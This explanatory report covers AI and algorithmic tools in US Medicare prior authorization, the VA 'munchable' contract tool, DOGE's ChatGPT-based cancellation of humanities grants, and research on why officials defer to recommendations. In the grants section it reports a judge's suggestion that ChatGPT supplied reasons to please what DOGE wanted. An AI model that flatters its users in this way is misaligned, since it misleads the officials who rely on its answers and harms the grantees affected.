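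The study's finding is evidence that the barrier reduces treatment, but it can't show whether the missing treatments were necessary. Use could fall by 15% whether a company refused only useless operations or wore doctors down with paperwork. To tell which happened, researchers would still need to follow patients who went without treatment and see whether they ended up in more pain, in hospital or no worse off.

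### Approvals, refusals and delays

In Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physicians had reviewed them, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Of every 100 requests, then, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those eventually were. If Cohere's own physicians approved those 22 after the software had passed them on, their review led to approval for more than half the requests that were not approved at first. If patients' doctors had to resubmit the requests with more evidence, 22 patients waited for treatment they were entitled to. The published summaries do not make clear which happened. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so it is unsurprising that the Texas rates are lower than the approval rate of about 92% in Medicare's privately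 run plans, with which critics have compared them.

Humata says it gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases in which the clinical data support approval. This figure excludes every case in which Humata thinks the data do not support approval, and any wrong refusals would be among those cases.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. The records it obtained show that companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Even after a prompt decision, doctors may have to wait for a tracking number from Medicare's computer system, which they must submit with the claim. One doctor reported waiting more than a month and a half. In Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion now often take four to eight,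 according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, which draws on a report by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from the state, and on data from hospitals there.

Virtix, the company in Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. It may have been refusing too many, or doctors may have been sending incomplete records to a system they didn't yet understand. The guide allows companies to refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, and the total doesn't separate those refusals from refusals made for medical reasons. A member of Congress said in June that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its delays. Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it had not received one, but EFF says the records confirm that CMS required it.

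In Ohio, one of the six states, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. It was still developing or testing some features in April. Approving everything was probably the safest choice for patients, and the rules permitted it because approvals don't require a clinician. For a time, requests were approved without review, but doctors still had to submit the paperwork and complained of long waits for answers. If use fell in Ohio during those months, refusals can't have been the reason. Analyzing the state separately could help show how much of the overall fall came from paperwork alone.

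There is still no figure for how often the clinicians approve a request that the software has marked for refusal, which would be the most useful number for judging them. In June, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for several related numbers, including how many refusals companies reverse after a discussion with the patient's doctor.

### The attempts to end the pilot

Opponents of WISeR have tried to defund it and to repeal it. A House committee approved a funding ban in 2025, but Congress left it out of the spending law it passed in February 2026. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to block funds for 2027, which suggests Republicans have doubts too. The ban would still need to pass the full House and Senate, as Healthcare Dive noted.

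The repeal attempt relied on the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the president's veto. CMS had issued WISeR as a notice, but in May the Government Accountability Office decided that the notice counted as a rule, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. That decision made a vote on repeal possible. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal.

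Citing the records EFF had obtained, TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reported in November that CMS still planned to expand the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Abe Sutton, the official in charge, said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering any changes to the list of services. The two statements are compatible if the additions come later. Such additions would matter because CMS has defended the pilot partly by saying that it excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay. A four-week wait, already miserable for a patient who needs a back injection, could shorten the life of one who needs cancer treatment.

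By November CMS had released about 1,800 pages to EFF. They show that within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct their performance. There is no public sign yet that CMS has removed any of the companies.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

More than half of people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer generally gains when it spends less on care. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes a rise in reports of blanket refusals made with the help of AI, particularly in these plans. The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model owned by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest of the insurers.

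nH Predict compares a patient who is leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and estimates how many days she will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors said they still needed. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Very few patients appealed, so that figure is not the model's error rate.

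The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the model predicted, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an employee's patients as a group, she could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner than predicted. If the report is accurate, the employees who dealt with patients had the authority to disagree with the model but a strong reason not to, whether the target applied to each patient or to the group.

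UnitedHealth replies that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the model as a guide that helps families and care providers plan what support a patient will need. The company says its medical directors decide what to cover, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. Those survived because the plan documents told members that physicians and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The court can therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without ruling on whether each patient needed more care.

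The public has learned little so far from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, mentions a deadline of 29 April 2026 for UnitedHealth to produce tens of thousands of documents about the model. Such documents go to the other side's lawyers and often stay confidential. The most useful evidence would be the predicted and actual dates when payment ended for patients who had a setback, such as a fall or an infection, after the model made its estimate. If UnitedHealth usually stopped paying for their care close to the predicted date, it would be hard to believe that the model was only a guide. A close match among patients who recovered as expected would prove much less, because an accurate model would produce one even if it were only a guide.

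## Choosing and cancelling government contracts with a model

People who lose out because a government agency used a model in its purchasing may never learn that it did. They are usually competitors of the winning company, or people who relied on a service that the agency cancelled. By contrast, when one of Medicare's contractors refuses a treatment, the patient and her doctor know about the refusal.

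### Where models enter a purchase

Software can produce a recommendation at every stage of a purchase. Before a tender opens, a search tool may suggest which companies to invite. When bids arrive, another may check bidders against lists of banned companies, and a language model may summarise or score their proposals. Auditors and competition authorities use software to look for corruption or collusion. Once a contract is running, a model may review it and suggest cancelling it.

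Software for detecting collusion looks for prices that honest competition would rarely produce. Suppose five companies bid for a county's road repairs, and the four losing bids are all within 1% of each other and about 10% above the winner. The companies might have agreed in advance who would win, or they might all buy asphalt from the same supplier, so someone has to investigate before accusing anyone.

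A company that a search tool leaves out may never hear of the tender. A losing bidder usually learns its score, but not necessarily what the score was based on. If a language model summarised a 200-page proposal and omitted the page on staff qualifications, the company might see only that it got 6 out of 10 for staffing. When an agency cancels a contract, the contractor finds out, but a patient who depends on the service may know only that the hospital no longer offers it.

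### The "munchable" contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts. On 26 February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. To meet the deadline, the VA would have had to review more than 2,500 contracts a day.

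DOGE turned to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation that obtained his code, reports that he started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day. The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, only a few pages. The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value. It then used the same pages to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, where "munchable" meant that the VA could cancel it.

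Lavingia's instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to mark services that VA staff could provide. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) explains that the model sorted contracts into levels by their distance from the patient, with a bedside nurse at level 0. The instructions did not explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. According to ProPublica, OpenAI had models that could read more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had a contract for.

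The model's output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up those values would have exposed the mistake, because they came to about $37 billion, more than half the value of all the VA's contracts. That total was just over $67 billion, according to the VA's own press release, reproduced by WeSalute. The correct values were also available in a public database.

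Some of the model's judgements were also poor. It marked internet service for VA offices as munchable on the grounds that it was too far removed from patient care. It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had found none of the details it was meant to find, and its reason was that nothing showed the work involved patients. It marked more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

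Lavingia revised the instructions after seeing early results, but ProPublica found that every clarification based on a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark for cancellation. He thought he had probably made one change because a colleague said the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only that kind of error makes a tool mark more contracts, including more that the agency needs.

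The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but it can't have chosen most of the roughly 600 that the VA says it cancelled. The VA announced 585 of those cancellations in early March, about two weeks before Lavingia arrived. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on his list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, though the VA may have had other reasons for cancelling them. The true overlap could be much larger, because the VA gave Congress incomplete lists. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancellations by June.

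### Whether VA staff could object

Lavingia said that no contract was terminated "without human review". He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and others decided which to cancel. The VA also says that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed the contracts several times. According to Lavingia, staff corrected the wrong values, so their review may have caught some errors. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions, which would have made it hard to know whom to persuade.

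The clearest evidence of how staff could object is an internal email about a contract on an earlier termination list. Staff had to send a justification up the chain of command, which on previous requests had been limited to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or about 40 words. One employee recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract. The email predates Lavingia's analysis, so it doesn't show how staff could challenge the AI's choices, and the VA may have changed the process by then.

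Some useful objections would fit within such a limit. The ceiling lift contract described in 190 characters what the lifts are for and why they need maintenance. It would be much harder to show in 40 words that the VA had no technicians who could take over the work, which is the kind of evidence needed to rebut a claim that staff could do it.

Some objections succeeded before Lavingia arrived, but only after the VA had announced the cancellations. The day after it celebrated about $2 billion in savings, the VA began reversing cancellations that might have affected medical care, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. Between April and November 2025, the VA cut its contracting staff, who are best placed to spot such mistakes, by about 15%, according to the Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2026).

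In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, senators said that using AI had cut out meaningful input from the VA's career experts. The letter cites ProPublica's reporting, so it isn't independent evidence. Two senators also asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. It would be most useful to know how many of the 2,000 flags staff rejected. If they rejected most of them, staff were probably able to overrule the tool in practice, although it would then have wasted much of their time.

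Contractors learned about the tool partly because Lavingia published its code in late March, with Musk's permission. Some wrote to him to ask why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. DOGE dismissed him after he spoke to a magazine about his work. Reporters obtained the list of flagged contracts from a source.

### The humanities grants

DOGE used a chatbot in a similar way to help cancel grants, and a lawsuit has revealed much more about that process. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, museums and archives. These were almost all the NEH grants still open from Joe Biden's presidency.

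The account comes from a ruling on 7 May by Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). NEH staff first rated each grant by how closely it related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government or grant administration before.

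Fox pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly, in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answers included these:

| Project | Why ChatGPT said it related to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It would share cultural heritage |
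| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Designing a pavilion for a whale skeleton | Visitors would have an inclusive experience |
| Studying how the plastics industry changed building codes | It showed the industry's influence on city officials |

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have worked out what DOGE wanted and supplied reasons to please it. The wording of the question alone may explain many of the answers. Most humanities projects concern a group of people or their culture, so a model asked whether they relate "at all" to an undefined idea can nearly always find a connection. Anyone who read 20 of the answers would probably have noticed this pattern.

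There is no sign that anyone at DOGE reviewed ChatGPT's reasons critically. The government could not give the court a single example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason and keeping the grant. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did object, telling Fox in an email on 1 April that DOGE should not cancel projects where the spreadsheet's explanation showed no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE sent out the termination letters with his name typed as the signature.

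McDonald later testified that he had been the final decision-maker. McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. The government also argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's reasons as its own.

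She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for their perceived views and association with the Biden administration, and violated equal protection by singling out projects about particular races, religions and other groups. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to terminate the grants. None of these conclusions depends on the use of AI, and the result would probably have been the same if Fox had written the explanations himself. Of the roughly 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, the court counted 1,057 that had been labelled as DEI and terminated for that reason. ChatGPT's main contribution may have been to quickly produce written reasons for cancellations that DOGE already wanted.

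The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case continues.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government advertised its use of AI, unlike the American officials, who played down the part AI had in their decisions. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people find services and documents.

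The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella, so a person remained answerable for it. The decree did not change Albania's 2020 procurement law, under which the agency making a purchase appoints a committee to evaluate the bids and the head of the agency approves the result. The government did not explain at the launch which of these tasks Diella would perform or how officials would check its work. By the end of 2025, the government had not shown that Diella had decided any tender.

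Software could make some kinds of corruption harder. If it checks every bidder's certificates in the same way and keeps a record, a bribed official can't quietly overlook a missing one. But an official can also rig a tender by writing requirements that only one company meets, and software that applies those requirements will choose that company. Whoever controls the software also gains influence. In December 2025 prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concern the officials' own conduct, not decisions by Diella, but they are a reason to have outside checks on the people who run a tender system.

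### Flags for auditors

Brazil and Ukraine have used software more modestly, to help people find suspicious tenders. Brazil's federal comptroller's office developed ALICE, which the national audit court also uses. It reads newly published tender documents and emails alerts to auditors. An auditor decides whether to look further and ask the purchasing agency for an explanation. This can happen before the agency awards the contract, so the agency may still be able to correct the tender.

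Ukraine publishes its tenders on a public website called Prozorro. In 2016 Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, launched Dozorro, where citizens, companies and campaigners can report problems with those tenders. In 2018 the group added a machine learning tool that flags suspicious tenders. It was trained on some 3,500 tenders that about 20 experts had marked as suspicious or not.

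Problems that are flagged often go uncorrected. In Dozorro's early years, its network reported violations in about 30,000 tenders. About 1,200 cases (4%) were corrected, and there were 22 criminal charges. These figures cover all of the network's work, much of which people did without AI. Some of the reports may have been mistaken, but the share is also low because Dozorro cannot make an agency change a tender or prosecutors open a case.

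Like Lavingia's tool, ALICE and Dozorro produce lists for people to review. When either flags a contract by mistake, an official usually just has to spend some time explaining it, because the auditor or campaigner who receives the flag can't cancel the contract and has no savings target to meet. The VA's reviewers, by contrast, worked through a list of proposed cancellations under a deadline and an order to cut spending.

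### Why the law wants a name

Procurement law generally makes a particular official responsible for a purchase and requires a written record of the reasons for it. Officials spending public money may be tempted to favour a friend or a bidder who gives them gifts. A record made at the time lets an auditor or a rival bidder compare the reasons with the bids. Under the long-standing US rule for competitive bids, the official who chooses the winner may use other people's analysis but must exercise independent judgement. A model's score could be part of that analysis, but the official still has to explain why one bid is better.

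To terminate a federal contract, the contracting officer must give the company written notice of when the termination takes effect and whether it covers all or part of the work. The company generally has up to a year to submit a settlement proposal. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026), which describes these rules, found that the Department of Homeland Security will save less from its terminations than it reported.

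### What a bid challenge can uncover

A company that thinks it lost a US federal contract unfairly can file a protest with GAO, usually within ten days of learning the grounds for it. The agency must then produce the relevant documents, and GAO decides within 100 days. The company's outside lawyers can often see confidential evaluations and rival bids if they agree not to share them with their client. In the 2024 financial year, about half of protesters got some relief, usually because the agency agreed to reconsider before GAO ruled.

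If a model helped to score the bids, the most useful records are the prompt, the text the model received, its original answer and the changes officials made. They could show that the model never received the last 50 pages of a proposal, or that an evaluator copied the model's score without opening the bid. Agencies need to save these records during scoring, because the same model may give a different answer if someone runs the prompt again. GAO gives less weight to explanations that an agency produces only after a protest.

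An agency's first set of documents can leave out its use of a model. In the humanities case, the government initially gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or keyword searches. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. It tried to withhold another 96 as privileged, but she ordered their release, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Exhibits listed in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* include text messages between NEH's leaders, as well as a spreadsheet of grants "to cancel" and "to keep". The grantees had sued without knowing about the chatbot. A company with only ten days to file a protest might never find out that an agency used a model unless it routinely asks.

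Many of the people affected cannot bring a challenge. GAO hears protests only from companies that bid, or could have bid, and have a direct financial interest. A company whose contract the government cancels can claim money, but it usually can't get the work back. At a Senate forum in June 2025, Benjamin Ambrose described fixing computer errors that kept veterans from receiving their benefits, under a VA contract that was later cancelled. He said nobody was left at the VA to do the work. His employer could seek a settlement, but the veterans could not protest because they were not party to the contract.

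## Why officials follow the recommendation

An official may follow a wrong recommendation because she believes it, or because disagreeing would cause her too much trouble. The case file looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Training or a clearer screen may help an official who has misjudged the evidence, but will do little for one who already thinks the software is wrong and doesn't have time to challenge it. Psychologists have tested the first explanation in experiments with thousands of people. The evidence for the second comes mostly from what happened in particular agencies, and researchers have measured very little of it.

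### Three Dutch experiments

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants played members of a Dutch school board and had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. About half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

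In each table, the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and often she had the best. A participant who dismissed her was following the score despite other evidence. The comparison with consultants matters because people may defer to any expert's score, and only a difference between the two groups would suggest that they defer to algorithms in particular.

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In about half the tables the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. This comparison included only participants of Dutch descent.

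| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | 605 citizens, February 2020 | 904 citizens, March 2020 | 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | Not compared | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | Not compared | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Automation bias did not appear in any of the three studies. About nine in ten participants rejected the score regardless of who had produced it, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants.

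The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Citizens were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name, but the difference is statistically significant only on a test that looks for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). The algorithm doesn't seem to have widened the gap between the two teachers. With consultants' scores, 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% the Dutch one, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% with the algorithm's scores. Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name than the one with the Dutch name.

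The timing of the survey probably explains much of that reversal. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair a month earlier, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the affair when asked for an example of government algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants had learned from the scandal, at least for a while. They also consider the possibility that respondents wanted to look unprejudiced because the survey panel was linked to the government.

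Other experiments do support selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe American studies in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the software more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Court records from Kentucky suggest a similar pattern among judges.

The school board task made disagreement very easy because the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score, and participants had no queue of other cases and no manager to answer to. A Dutch tax official with an unexplained fraud score had to search for the contrary evidence. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether officials will look for a warning sign, though they suggest that most people will act on one when it is in front of them and nothing discourages them from acting. If participants had believed the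 95% figure, rejecting the score nine times in ten would look more like too little trust than good judgement.

The evidence of automation bias is much stronger in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that doctors and pilots defer more than officials do because they are used to software that works. If so, officials may defer more as their tools improve.

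### When the advice comes with reasons

A numerical score, such as a 4, comes with no explanation, but a language model can write a confident paragraph explaining why a claimant doesn't qualify, and that paragraph reads just as well when it is wrong.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps. These caseworkers help people apply, through non-profit organisations. They don't decide claims, but they need to know the same rules as the officials who do. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The others also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question, and the researchers fixed in advance what share of the suggestions would be right, from 53% to 100%.

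Chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers overall. They answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 76% with the most accurate chatbots. But on the questions that some participants saw with wrong suggestions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 38% to 18.5%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up answers they would have got right alone, though this result is based on only four questions. There is stronger evidence that caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was was close to zero, at 0.04.

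Several experiments have tested whether written reasons make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 members of the public judged, for example, whether a student had passed a course. Some saw only a language model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw an explanation followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports much the same for richer displays of advice. With the plainest display, people followed 68% of correct advice and 56% of wrong advice. With the richest, they followed 77% and 65%, but were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

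Sources can help people reject a model's wrong answers, but they can also make those answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw a model's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of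 the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

These results are compatible, because opening a citation protects readers when they see that it doesn't support the answer but misleads them when they find a passage that seems to fit. The physicians' numbers are small, though, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the wrong answers with plausible citations may have been more plausible than the others even without the citations.

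There is fairly good evidence that people agree with a recommendation more often when it comes with written reasons, including when they shouldn't. It is less certain that fluent prose causes this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it reviewed had tested directly. Marusich and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they varied the writing style. They found signs that persuasive wording made people worse at spotting errors, though these came from an exploratory analysis.

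Few of these experiments involved officials, but *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system with the staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The system suggested what to follow up in a disputed claim and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. It did not recommend an outcome, so the trial can't show whether staff would reject a wrong recommendation. Staff rated the system highly, but those who used it worked no faster and no better than colleagues in the trial who had no AI. Officials may therefore sincerely tell their agency that a tool helps them when it doesn't.

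### Distrust of the software

People can also trust software too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It tends to appear after someone has seen the software fail, because people forgive a machine's mistake less easily than a person's. The Dutch civil servants may have reacted this way to a failure they had only read about.

The same person can trust software too much in some cases and too little in others. The caseworkers in Los Angeles who gave up correct answers for wrong suggestions also rejected many correct suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, when copying it would have given them 100%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected correct advice in about two-thirds of all overrides. General warnings to trust the software less are therefore a poor remedy, since they may lead people to reject more correct advice as well as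 more wrong advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who were told the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on a model to match its accuracy within a few rounds, but notes that such feedback may be rare in real settings. It is rare in a benefits office. If an official wrongly refuses a claim on the software's recommendation and the claimant doesn't appeal, the official never learns of the mistake and may count the case as another that the software got right.

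### What it costs to disagree

When an official spots an error, her agency may have made it hard to act on. Often, only overrides require paperwork. Polish job centre staff could accept a profile as it stood but had to justify changing it. If a justification takes 15 minutes, an official who disagrees with four recommendations in a day spends an hour more than a colleague who accepts all four. Where a supervisor must sign off, the official also has to wait, and has to persuade someone who hasn't met the claimant and would share the responsibility for a mistake.

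de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The city's public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers use that power. They might be short of time, and might have to write a report justifying any departure from Avola, which quality staff would then check. She or he was raising a possibility, and the researchers did not interview caseworkers or count overrides. Most evidence about this cost is of that kind.

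It is reasonable to ask officials for their reasons, but asking only those who disagree with the recommendation distorts their decisions. It can also lead officials to hide their disagreement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of child welfare workers who openly overrode a tool's mistakes, and of others who altered the information they entered until the tool gave a result they could accept.

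Under caseload targets, time spent checking one case is taken from the next. The targets may also affect judgement. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in which pilots, doctors and soldiers were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot on their minds. A manager who raises the target may therefore create automation bias in people who would otherwise have checked, which can make mental and institutional causes hard to separate. Faster tools won't necessarily relieve the pressure. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, raises the possibility that rising expectations are absorbing the time that AI saves. If Nevada's referees can draft a ruling in five minutes, their managers may come to expect rulings at that pace.

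Officials also defer when they can't see how a score arose. Like the Dutch tax officials, they can search the whole file and still not know whether they have found what raised the score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. Knowing how often the software is wrong would also help officials decide when to overrule it. According to de Troya and colleagues, the Dutch city's assessment of how Avola affects people's rights gave no error rate because, it said, errors did occur but were too marginal to quantify. A caseworker who reads that will probably assume that she is the one who is wrong when she disagrees with the software.

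Some recommendations reflect a budget as well as a person's needs. Suppose an agency can pay for 10,000 hours of home care a week and scales its formula so that the awards add up to 10,000. An official who reads "20 hours" may take it as an estimate of what a man needs, when it is his share of the available hours. She may be right that he needs 30, and her manager may also be right that there is no money for the other ten. Moon and colleagues cite research showing that designers of tools for homelessness and other social services prioritise saving money and efficiency, and that predictions often don't account for the shortage of homes or foster families. Unless the agency shows the estimate of need separately from the limit on spending, an official can't tell whether she is disputing the estimate or asking for an exception to the limit.

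Officials may also lose the skill of judging cases themselves. An official who has spent five years approving drafts has had little practice at weighing two conflicting witnesses, and a recruit who started after the software arrived may never have done it. Deferring then becomes more sensible for each of them, because their own judgement is less reliable, and the agency loses the people who could have noticed the software going wrong. The evidence for this is thin. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats lost skill as a long-term risk, based on a few trial interviews with doctors and earlier reviews.

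Fear of blame may matter more than any of these reasons, but it is the hardest to study because few people will tell a researcher that they let a bad decision through to protect themselves. Reports that UnitedHealth managers required staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length show how an employer can create this fear, but not how much it changes decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also mention the idea that software acts as a "moral buffer", making officials feel less responsible for the result. This would weaken the guilt that might otherwise counteract their fear of blame.

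### A calculation of blame

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an official gets 10 units of blame if she overrides a correct recommendation, but only 1 if she accepts a wrong one, because she can point to the computer. Overriding also takes effort, which she dislikes as much as 0.5 units of blame. If she gets no blame for correct decisions and wants to minimize her expected blame and effort, she will override only when she thinks the recommendation is more than about 95% likely to be wrong.

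If she overrides, she can expect to pay 0.5 + 10 × (1 − *p*). If she agrees, she can expect to pay 1 × *p*. Overriding is cheaper for her only when

**0.5 + 10(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95.**

Suppose an official is 80% sure that a family's income figure is wrong. Her penalty is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for overriding and 0.8 for agreeing, so she agrees. If she judges her own certainty well, in 100 such cases she lets through about 80 mistakes she had noticed.

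| Blame for a mistaken override | Blame for a mistaken agreement | Effort of overriding | Overriding pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

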